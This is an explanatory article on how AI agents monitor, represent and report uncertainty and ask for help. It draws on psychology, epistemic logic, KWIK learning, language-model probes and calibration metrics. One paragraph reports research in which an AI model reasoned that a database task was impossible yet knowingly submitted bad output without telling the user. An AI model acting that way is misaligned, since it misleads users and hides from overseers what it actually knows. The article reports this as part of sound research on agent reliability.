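# How artificial agents report what they know and ask for help

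## What it means for an artificial agent to know what it knows

An artificial agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions and reading their results. It can also have an internal record of which facts about the task it has, which it lacks and which it could still look up. Psychologists call the human version of this ability metacognition, which means monitoring one's own cognition and using the result to control what one does next. The interest in artificial agents is mostly practical, because an agent that can recognize the limits of its knowledge can warn someone, or ask, before it acts on a wrong assumption.

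In a database task from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to count "quick pit stops". The agent can inspect the tables, read the accompanying notes on business terms, and run queries. None of this material specifies how short a stop has to be to count as quick, which only the person who wants the count knows.

The agent can guess a cut-off, such as 25 seconds, and use it to write the query. It can also keep searching the files, hand the task back unfinished, or ask. Some searching is sensible in any case, because the phrase does not look like a problem until the agent has gone through the tables and notes and found no cut-off.

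### Four abilities that can come apart

Whatever the agent does, it helps to keep four things separate:

- having the knowledge, in this case the cut-off;
- representing that one has it or lacks it, so that something inside the agent differs between the two cases and can influence what it does;
- reporting this to someone else;
- acting on it, by searching further, stopping or asking where the agent would otherwise have gone ahead.

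An agent's knowledge state is what it does and does not know that is relevant to its task, including what it could find out without help. A knowledge report is any signal to others about that state, such as a confidence figure, an "I don't know" or a named gap like "the cut-off is missing".

Suppose the agent assumes a cut-off of 25 seconds, which happens to be right. It gets full marks on a test that scores only the count. But it never noticed that the cut-off was missing, and on the next task it will assume one that is wrong. Trinh and colleagues make this criticism of earlier coding benchmarks, where a lucky guess at a missing requirement earns the same score as asking about it.

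An agent can guess correctly without knowing the answer, and it can also fail to represent that it knows something. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position* that a chatbot may ask its user for information it already has, simply because its training data contained that question in similar conversations.

An agent may also doubt its answer without telling the user. In transcripts that Trinh and colleagues examined, the model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned that a database task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. They classed 20 transcripts as alignment failures, meaning that the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 9 of these, the agent knowingly submitted bad output, a share of 45%, which is rough because the sample is small. The agent in those runs had no tool for asking a person, but the share was similar, 8 in 20, when it had one.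 A developer could find the agent's doubt by reading the log, but a user who received only the answer would not see it.

A wider set of studies points to the same gap between what a language model represents and what it reports. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) treats uncertainty as an internal representation and confidence as its outward expression. In the studies it reviews, the probabilities that a model assigned to its possible answers tended to track correctness better than the confidence it stated in words.

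Finally, the agent might write "no cut-off given, 25 seconds assumed" and submit its count. This is a proper knowledge report, and an attentive reader can correct the assumption. But the count rests on the same guess, and if another program uses the number without the note, the report has no effect. This may be good behaviour where a wrong count is easy to redo, but the agent has not used its doubt to decide what to do.

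Here, "know" has a functional meaning. An agent knows the cut-off if it can use the right figure wherever the task calls for it. It knows that it lacks the cut-off if some internal state tracks the lack and can change what the agent does. This definition does not settle whether the agent is conscious or whether it introspects, meaning that it learns about its own states in a way that outside observers cannot.

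Research on small children distinguishes monitoring one's own mental states from talking about them. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) cites a study in which 20-month-olds, who do not yet talk about their mental states, selectively turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Theorists disagree about how to describe such behaviour. Some hold that uncertainty is metacognitive only when the subject explicitly judges that it is uncertain. Others accept feelings of uncertainty as enough, but they take those feelings to be conscious, so a machine could meet the functional definition without meeting theirs.

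A purely functional definition also risks being too broad, since the body's unconscious balance system monitors and corrects itself too. One reply in Proust's article is that metacognition assesses the quality of information in activities such as remembering, categorising and solving problems, while balance involves no such assessment. This reply works for machines as well as for people.

### Monitoring and control

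Psychology has a standard description of how a system goes from representing a gap in its knowledge to acting on it. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level. They call the upward flow of information that updates this model monitoring, and the downward flow that starts, continues or ends an activity control. They compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking brings back no information, so a system that controls itself needs monitoring as a separate component. The object level has no model of the meta level.

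In the pit-stop task, the object level reads tables and drafts the query. Each search result updates an estimate of what the query still needs. After the first table, the estimate might be "cut-off not found, notes still unread", and control sends the agent to the notes. If the notes don't contain the cut-off either, the estimate becomes "cut-off not available in the files", and control has to choose whether to stop, ask or guess.

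Nelson and Narens describe the search of human memory in much the same terms. A person who has not yet found an answer keeps looking as long as the feeling of knowing it stays strong enough and the search seems worth the time. Once they find a candidate answer, they give it only if their confidence in it passes a threshold, which can shift with the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones. This scheme concerns a single person's memory and does not include asking someone else. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, account for asking others with what they call an input-seeking process, which obtains the information that a problem-solving strategy needs to work. Their example is a leading cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows more about the patient's history.

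Monitoring and control can each exist without the other. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism "spylike" if it has information about a system but no power over it, which fits doubt that an agent never voices or acts on. They also describe control without feedback. An agent that opened every task with the same three questions, whatever its files contained, would be an example, though it might seem careful in a short conversation.

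A complete loop can still rely on bad information. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, with no time limit, and then recalled 49%. In another, people's judgements of which answers they would later recognise were highly consistent but had almost no predictive value. Nelson and Narens likened this to a fun-house mirror, which reliably shows a false image. They eventually concluded that people had never stored the items in long-term memory well enough to monitor them. They were able to find the problem because they treated people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds and checked people's judgements against their performance. The same method applies directly to machines, since a model can give the same confidence figure every time without that figure being accurate.

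Work on language models often uses "metacognition" more loosely than the two-level account does. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and finds no agreed definition; many papers apply the term to any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. Under the two-level account, a model must use what it monitors to control itself, so its assessment of an answer must affect whether or how it revises. A model that rewrites every answer because it is instructed to does not meet this requirement.

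Monitoring produces second-order judgements. "There were 212 quick pit stops" is a first-order judgement about the world, and "That count is probably right" is a second-order judgement about the first. (Some psychologists call these "type 1" and "type 2" judgements.) In a typical experiment, a participant first decides what a faint image shows and then rates their confidence in the decision.

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* reviews research in which people's confidence ratings generally followed their accuracy but carried less information than the decisions themselves. Some researchers take this as a sign of a separate metacognitive system with its own noise. The paper raises a more modest possibility, that rating confidence is harder than deciding, because a decision only requires choosing a category, while a rating requires a fine-grained estimate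 of how strong the evidence was.

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, argue that when confidence draws on different information from the decision, judging one's own performance is computationally like inferring how well another person has performed. That inference can be wrong. The pit-stop agent might check its query line by line, find no error and report high confidence, because it checked only the code and not the 25 seconds it had assumed.

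### Missing knowledge and chance

An agent may be unsure because it lacks information or because the outcome is a matter of chance. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference with an unfamiliar coin. After a few flips, it is still unclear whether the coin is fair, but more flips would help settle the question. Uncertainty that more information would remove is called epistemic. The next flip is unpredictable even when the coin is known to be fair, and this uncertainty due to chance is called aleatoric.

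The same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose two observers each start out thinking that every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. One sees two heads in four flips and estimates the chance of heads at 50%, with a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The other sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips and also estimates 50%, but with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. They make the same forecast for the next flip, but only the observer who has seen four flips would learn much from watching longer.

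One common formula, which Kirchhof and colleagues discuss, quantifies the two parts. Total uncertainty about the outcome equals the average uncertainty that would remain if one knew the coin's bias, plus the amount that learning the bias would remove. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a coin known to be fair, the total is one bit, all of it due to chance. A trick coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails also gives a total of one bit, but all of it is epistemic, and seeing a single flip removes it.

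Some researchers reject this accounting and measure epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses remain plausible. Only two remain for the trick coin, so by their measure its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. The formula seems the better guide for an agent deciding whether to seek information, because it reflects the fact that one easy observation would settle which hypothesis is true.

In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out that the source of an agent's uncertainty matters little if the agent must answer at once, but does matter if it can refuse, delay or gather information. For example, someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about a coin flip, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word.

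Whether an agent can remove its uncertainty depends on what information it can get. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict its fall better than chance, so what had looked like chance would turn out to be missing knowledge. Similarly, an agent that has only its files can't find the pit-stop cut-off however much it works, but its uncertainty about the figure becomes removable once it can ask the person who wants the count.

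Kirchhof and colleagues use the term "underspecification uncertainty" for cases where a request leaves out information needed to answer it, and they distinguish this from gaps in what a model has learned. Their example is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. More training data cannot resolve this uncertainty, because the model would still not know which country the user means. They cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, contain such ambiguities.

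### Two kinds of agent

Most experiments on these abilities use one of two kinds of agent. One is the reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error. It takes an action in an environment such as a game or a simulated building, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. It stores what it has learned in its policy, the rule that links situations to actions, and often in estimates of how much reward to expect from each situation. It normally has no language, so if its designers want it to ask for help, they have to add asking to its list of actions, usually with a penalty for each use.

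A language-model agent is built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Software around the model lets it call tools, such as a search engine or a database, and feeds the results back to it over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes each turn as an action, an observation and an update to the state of the environment. The agent can read the full log of its own exchanges but sees the database only through its queries, so part of what it needs to know is always hidden from it. In the paper's example, an agent that books flights has to decide whether to complete a reservation or first ask about dates, budget and stopovers. A wrong assumption at that point can affect all the later steps and lead to a purchase that is hard to undo.

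Developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning, so the categories overlap, but they pose different problems for anyone who studies knowledge reports. When a reinforcement learning agent uses its ask action, the designers know which signal they added and how much reward the agent lost by using it. A language model can produce "I'm not sure" from the start, because people often write it. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that when a model lists possible answers to express uncertainty, the list may reflect its internal state or may only repeat possibilities that appeared together in its training text.

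## How an agent can represent the limits of its knowledge

An agent can report a gap in its knowledge only if it represents that gap internally. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, shows how much it would take to represent every gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) explains the standard model with Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The yard contains a hen that clucks constantly and may also contain a dog that never barks. The model lists four possible worlds, one for each combination of the hen and dog being present or absent, and links the worlds that Zoe cannot tell apart. She can tell that there is a hen but not whether there is also a dog, so the model links the world with both animals to the world with only the hen.

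In this model, Zoe knows something if it is true in every world that she cannot tell from the actual one. Logicians write Kp for "the agent knows that p" and ¬Kp for "the agent does not know that p". Two principles then describe what an agent knows about its own knowledge:

- Positive introspection: if Kp, then KKp. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
- Negative introspection: if ¬Kp, then K¬Kp. An agent that does not know something knows that it does not.

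Both hold for Zoe. Suppose she does not know that the yard is free of dogs. Then at least one world she cannot tell from the actual one contains a dog. She would also be unable to rule out that dog in any other world she cannot tell from the actual one. She therefore lacks the knowledge in every such world, which is what it means to know that she lacks it.

Real agents violate negative introspection because they have gaps in their knowledge that they have not noticed. An agent that uses a cut-off of 25 seconds in its pit-stop query, without noticing that it was not given one, is unaware that it doesn't know the cut-off. The proof above fails for this agent because the model assumes a complete list of relevant propositions, and the agent's list never included the cut-off. The encyclopedia describes negative introspection as a "closed world assumption", which suits the perfectly rational agents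 of game theory.

The principle would also make some confident errors impossible. Suppose the true cut-off is 20 seconds but the agent believes it knows that the cut-off is 25. The agent does not know this, because nobody can know something false. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know. If agents believe whatever they know, it also believes that it does not know, which contradicts its belief that it does. An agent with consistent beliefs could never make this error, but language models that confidently state falsehoods seem to make it often.

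Positive introspection has critics too. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objects that knowledge often rests on slightly inexact observation. Suppose an observer can know that a stop took under 25 seconds only if that would still be true had the stop lasted a second longer. The observer can know this about a stop of 23.5 seconds. But to know that they know it, they would also have to know it if the stop had lasted 24.5 seconds, and then they couldn't, because another second would take the stop past 25 seconds.

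### Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduces KWIK, a framework that requires a learning program to recognize what it doesn't know. The learner receives one input at a time and either predicts the output or replies "I don't know". A single prediction outside a set tolerance makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a set limit. After an "I don't know", the learner sees the true output, possibly with some noise. The number of these replies is also bounded, so a learner can't succeed by never predicting.

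The simplest KWIK algorithms keep a list of hypotheses and eliminate those that turn out to be wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he or she is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner has to predict whether a given group will fight. If the patrons are Ana, Ben and Cho, there are six hypotheses about who has which role. Three evenings might go like this:

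1. All three come. The peacemaker is present under every hypothesis, so the learner predicts no fight, although it has not yet learned anything.
2. Ana comes alone. The two hypotheses that make her the instigator predict a fight and the other four do not, so the learner replies "I don't know". There is no fight, and it drops those two.
3. Ana and Ben come. Only one remaining hypothesis predicts a fight, with Ben as instigator and Cho as peacemaker. The learner replies "I don't know", a fight breaks out, and this hypothesis is the only one left.

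From then on the learner can predict every evening. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with six gives that reply at most five times. With 20 patrons there are 380 hypotheses, so the learner gives at most 379 such replies. A learner that memorised each group's outcome might need more than a million.

This caution can lead to a very large number of "I don't know" replies. Suppose a rule is true only when all the conditions in some subset of n possible conditions hold. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "false" whenever it is unsure, and it will learn the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may need a number of "I don't know" replies that grows like 2 to the power n/2. With 40 conditions, the first learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need on the order of a million "I don't know" replies.

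The learner's accuracy is also guaranteed only if the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose the bar has no peacemaker, and Ana and Ben fight whenever they are both there. The learner's prediction for the first evening is now wrong, but the learner does not find out, because it sees outcomes only after saying "I don't know". The next two evenings go as before. The learner settles on Ben as instigator and Cho as peacemaker, and it will confidently predict a fight when Ben comes alone.

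The algorithm can detect that the true hypothesis is missing from its list if it eliminates every hypothesis on the list. This can never happen in the bar example, because the learner sees an outcome only when its remaining hypotheses disagree, and with two possible outcomes, whichever one occurs will fit at least one of them. Li and colleagues left open the problem of a true hypothesis outside the list. It resembles the unnoticed gap in epistemic logic, since in both cases the agent can doubt only what is already on its list.

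KWIK also assumes that a learner that admits ignorance is then given the answer. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse case, in which a learner sees the right answer if it predicts, but receives a fixed penalty and no answer if it abstains. A language-model agent can be in either situation. It may get the cut-off by asking the user, but it learns nothing about the cut-off if it hands the task back unfinished.

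### Disagreement and novelty

Neural networks do not keep an explicit list of hypotheses, so researchers use other signals of ignorance, such as disagreement among several learners. In an example from Li and colleagues, one learner assumes that the output is the input's distance from an unknown point, and another that the outputs lie on a straight line. Both are given two examples, in which an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of 8 gives 4. For an input of 1, the distance learner then predicts 3 and the line learner predicts about 1.67. Because they disagree, the combined program replies "I don't know". It then receives the correct answer, 3, and removes the line learner.

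An ensemble applies this idea to neural networks. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compares their predictions. If two networks both predict a 50% chance of a fight, the uncertainty seems to come from chance. If one predicts 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but at least one network is badly wrong and more data would show which. Disagreement is therefore a signal of epistemic uncertainty. It lacks KWIK's guarantee, however, because networks trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction.

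A novelty detector compares a new input with those the system has already received. In a small environment, it can count how often the agent has visited each situation. With richer inputs, it may measure the distance from the new input to the nearest training examples.

But an agent can sometimes work out the answer for an input it has never seen. In another example from Li and colleagues, an agent learns the costs of roads, each described by three numbers. The cost is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that the agent does not know. The agent has seen that (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It has never seen (0, 1, 1), but it can subtract the second road from the first to find that the cost must be 2. It cannot work out the cost of (0, 0, 1) from what it has seen, so that is a real gap in its knowledge. A detector that flagged every new input as unknown would wrongly flag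 (0, 1, 1).

### Signals from a language model's answers

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability it gives to the letter "B" can therefore serve as its confidence in option B. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at the AI company Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. With lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched how often the answers were right on a wide range of tasks. The match was much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the largest model tended not to choose even when it was right.

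Confidence is harder to measure in free-form answers, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. A model may be sure that the first US president was Washington and still divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington". Token probabilities also partly measure how predictable the wording is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) gave 784 factual questions to Alibaba's small model Qwen3-1.7B. The average probability per token was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Some of the highest probabilities belonged to fluent statements of things the model did not know.

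Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that compare the answers' wording from those that compare their meaning. Semantic entropy, which compares meaning, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. If ten differently worded answers name Washington six times, Adams three times and Jefferson once, the semantic entropy is about 1.3 bits. If all ten name Washington, it is zero. A measure that treated each wording as a separate answer would give about 3.3 bits in both cases.

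Agreement among repeated answers shows that a model is consistent, but it may be consistently wrong. Disagreement doesn't always show a lack of knowledge either, since a model that knows what a composite number is may give a different correct answer each time it is asked for any composite number up to 100. Repeated sampling is also slow, because every extra answer takes another run of the model.

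### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers. The model first proposed an answer. The researchers then showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true", called P(True). Without worked examples, these estimates were often close to 50% and poorly calibrated. They improved when the prompt contained 20 examples, and again when the model saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. Seeing the samples helped less with long answers, such as computer programs. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general.

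P(True) is a judgement about a particular answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate, made before the model answers, of whether it will answer correctly. The researchers produced it in these steps:

1. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them right or wrong.
2. If 20 of the 30 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know".
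3. They gave the model an extra output and trained the whole model to predict these labels from the question alone.

This method treats lucky guesses as knowledge. A model that picked random whole numbers up to 100 would answer the composite-number question correctly about three times in four, so the method would label it as mostly knowing the answer.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) distinguished well between those the largest model could answer and those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.86. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it cannot, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When P(IK) was trained only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.93 for arithmetic but 0.61 for predicting the last word of a story. Adding stories, arithmetic and programming to the training data raised the story score to 0.85, which suggests that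 much of the original weakness was a failure to generalize to new kinds of task.

P(IK) responded to information in the prompt, even though it was trained on questions alone. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%. P(IK) rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. This suggests that such a signal could help an agent notice when its files contain a fact it was missing.

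It is less clear whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is for any model. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design with different training data, using questions that only one of the two could answer. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only A could. P(IK) therefore seems to depend partly on the model itself, but the gaps of five and seven points are small.

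Later studies looked for a better signal in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They usually used a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from these numbers whether an answer will be right. Many probes score well, but part of their success comes from information available without looking inside the model. Kazei compared probes with classifiers that used only the question's text, subject and expected difficulty. The hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B added about 2 percentage points in predicting correctness, a difference within the noise. Those of Llama 3.2 3B added 21 to 25 points on two other sets of trivia questions.

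Predictors that use only a model's output can also rival those that use its hidden states. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a predictor that already used output signals, which raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models wrote free text. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) used a probe to predict when a model would be sensitive to misleading shortcuts in physics problems. The probe had no statistically clear advantage over a measure based on output entropy, though with 135 groups of problems the test could have missed a moderate one.

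*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined hidden states early in a model's reasoning. Once the predictor accounted for question difficulty, the hidden states added little when comparing different questions, but they still helped to separate right from wrong attempts at the same question. An agent deciding whether to trust its current attempt needs this kind of information. For most other purposes, signals that take little compute seem to do nearly as well, at least in the models these studies used.

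### Recognition and refusal inside language models

Some researchers have looked for the mechanism that makes a model decline to answer. They call a pattern of internal activity a "feature" when it goes with something recognisable, such as a person's name. Kazei reports that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found features in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to known entities and suppress refusals. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, found the same in Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced the steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

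In their account, a "can't answer" circuit is on by default. When a question contains a name the model recognises, the known-entity features switch the circuit off and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the circuit stays on and the model declines. The model can therefore register ignorance through a failure of recognition, without separately representing everything it doesn't know.

This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the particular fact requested. Suppose a user asks which primary school a famous chemist attended. The model may have been trained on thousands of pages about the chemist and none about the school. The familiar name can still switch off the "can't answer" circuit, and the model then names a plausible school. Novelty detectors have the same weakness, since nothing about the question looks new.

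Kazei's results suggest that some models rely on even cruder cues. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of the 784 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. The model never refused a question about an obscure earlier fact, although it got two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong man when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Kazei found no distinct internal feature for such errors and suggests that the model answers by default, even when the fact is missing. This is the opposite of the default that Lindsey and colleagues describe, so the mechanism probably varies between models.

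Refusals were easier to predict than errors. A probe of Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state, taken before the first word of the answer, predicted whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly 7 points better than the best classifier that used only the question. For Gemma 2 2B the advantage was 16 points. Kazei then pushed the hidden state in one direction. A strong enough push made Qwen start every answer with the words of a refusal, but only about a third became complete refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. The opposite push turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers unchanged. The direction seems to control whether the model begins to refuse, and to have little to do with whether it has the fact.

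### Uncertainty over many steps

When an agent takes many steps, a small doubt about each one can add up to a large doubt about the result. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67%. An agent can also reduce doubt along the way by asking the user. If four cut-offs for a "quick" pit stop seem equally likely, the agent has two bits of uncertainty about which one the user means, and a clear reply reduces this to zero.

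Oh and colleagues define the total uncertainty of a run as the uncertainty in the user's first request plus, for each turn, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the response from the user or a tool. No term can be negative, so the total never falls during the run. They argue that a useful measure must also account for what the agent learns, so it should treat a question to the user, which may remove uncertainty, differently from a purchase.

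Oh and colleagues found that common signals of uncertainty were poor predictors of whether an agent would succeed on τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of shops, phone companies and other businesses. They averaged token probabilities, entropy and stated confidence over each run. AUROC scores for GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. In the phone-company tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

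One reason may be that averaging confidence over a run hides the one step where the agent guessed. In the pit-stop task, once the agent has written 25 seconds into its query, the remaining steps follow easily from that figure, and the model may be highly confident in each of them. High uncertainty at a step can also mislead, because several next steps may be equally good, in the same way that many composite numbers would be correct.

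Other methods have practical limits. Users cannot get token probabilities from many leading models, and sampling every step of a long run several times takes a lot of computation. Progress is also hard to measure, because most tests check only whether the agent succeeded at the end. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found that four evaluate every turn.

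## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A well-calibrated agent is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, while a poorly calibrated one can be too confident or not confident enough overall. Metacognitive sensitivity is a separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes an agent's right answers from its wrong ones, and it is low when confidence is much the same for both.

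Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests like the pit-stop count, and each gets 70 right. Agent A reports 70% confidence every time. Agent B reports 90% on its 70 correct counts and 60% on its 30 wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar pair of models to show that a common calibration score can favour the less useful one.

### Three scores for two agents

That score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

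ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Agent A has a single group, with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy, so its error is 0. Agent B reports 90% confidence 70% of the time and is always right when it does, a gap of 0.1. It reports 60% the other 30% of the time and is always wrong, a gap of 0.6. Its error is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Agents A and B are both right 70% of the time, but agent A always reports a confidence of 0.7, while agent B reports 0.9 when it is right and 0.6 when it is wrong. Agent A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and agent B scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.115. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than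 a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Agent A scores 0.5 because all its answers tie, and agent B scores 1 because its right answers always have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

| Measure | Best value | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.21 | 0.115 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Only B can use its confidence to decide which requests to ask about. If B asks whenever its confidence is below 75%, it asks about exactly the 30 requests it would get wrong. Under the same rule, A asks about all 100, and with a threshold of 70% or lower, it never asks. If A picked 30 requests at random to ask about, it would catch about 9 of its 30 errors.

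Someone still has to choose B's threshold from its past results. A user who took its figures at face value might accept anything above 50%, and B would then never ask for help. A developer who knows B's record can fix this by replacing its 90% with 100% and its 60% with 0%, which brings both its calibration error and its Brier score to zero. The same fix cannot help A, because A gives all its answers the same confidence.

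Calibration error therefore does not measure whether confidence varies with correctness. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. If one group held all of B's answers, average confidence would be 81% and accuracy 70%, so B's calibration error would fall from 0.25 to 0.11 even though its behaviour had not changed.

The Brier score is sensitive to both faults, but it also improves with accuracy. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% scores 0.09, a better score than B's, although its reports don't help in deciding when to ask. AUROC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. The AUROC is perfect, but anyone who believed the reported figures would be badly misled.

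Real models fall far short of B's perfect separation. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that AUROC is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time must discard more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

These scores also treat each answer as a separate event. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that these measures come from classification tasks and do not capture the failures of agents that repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence, check a result or seek help.

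### Allowing for how hard the task is

AUROC has another weakness, which is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, shows why. Suppose an agent has to decide whether sentences are positive or negative. Each sentence produces some internal evidence, which is higher on average for positive sentences, and the agent answers "positive" when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d' ("d-prime"). Researchers calculate it from the agent's answers:

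d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the agent calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d' is z(0.84) − z(0.16), which is about 1 − (−1) = 2.

An answer is more likely to be right when the evidence is far from the threshold, so an ideal agent bases its confidence on that distance. In the simplest version of the model, this agent has an AUROC of about 0.66 when d' is 1 and about 0.80 when d' is 2. It uses its evidence as well as possible in both cases, so its AUROC is higher in the second only because the task is easier.

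Meta-d' corrects for this. It is the d' that an ideal agent would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the agent's actual d' gives a ratio that measures metacognitive efficiency. If d' is 2 but the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal agent with a d' of 1.5, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means the agent's confidence uses all the evidence behind its decision. The ratio can exceed 1 if the agent gets more evidence after it has decided.

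Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers and 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the". They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence ratings reflected only some of the information it had used to decide.

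For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC changed from task to task along with d', while the ratio did not change significantly. Mistral on the speech task had a higher ratio than DeepSeek on the sentiment task but a lower AUROC, because the speech task was harder.

The ratio assumes that evidence follows normal distributions, and recent work in psychology has challenged the claim that it is fully independent of task performance and of a general tendency to be confident. It also requires a choice between two options, which free-form factual questions don't offer. Cacioli explains that applying the method to these questions anyway means calculating d' and meta-d' from the same table of correct and incorrect answers, so the ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does.

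An earlier version of Cacioli's paper made this mistake, and the current version withdraws those ratios. Liu and colleagues repeat some of them in their survey, so those passages are unreliable. Cacioli now measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is removed by knowing the agent's confidence, as a share of the total. This measure doesn't require a two-way choice. Agent A would score 0 and agent B would score 1.

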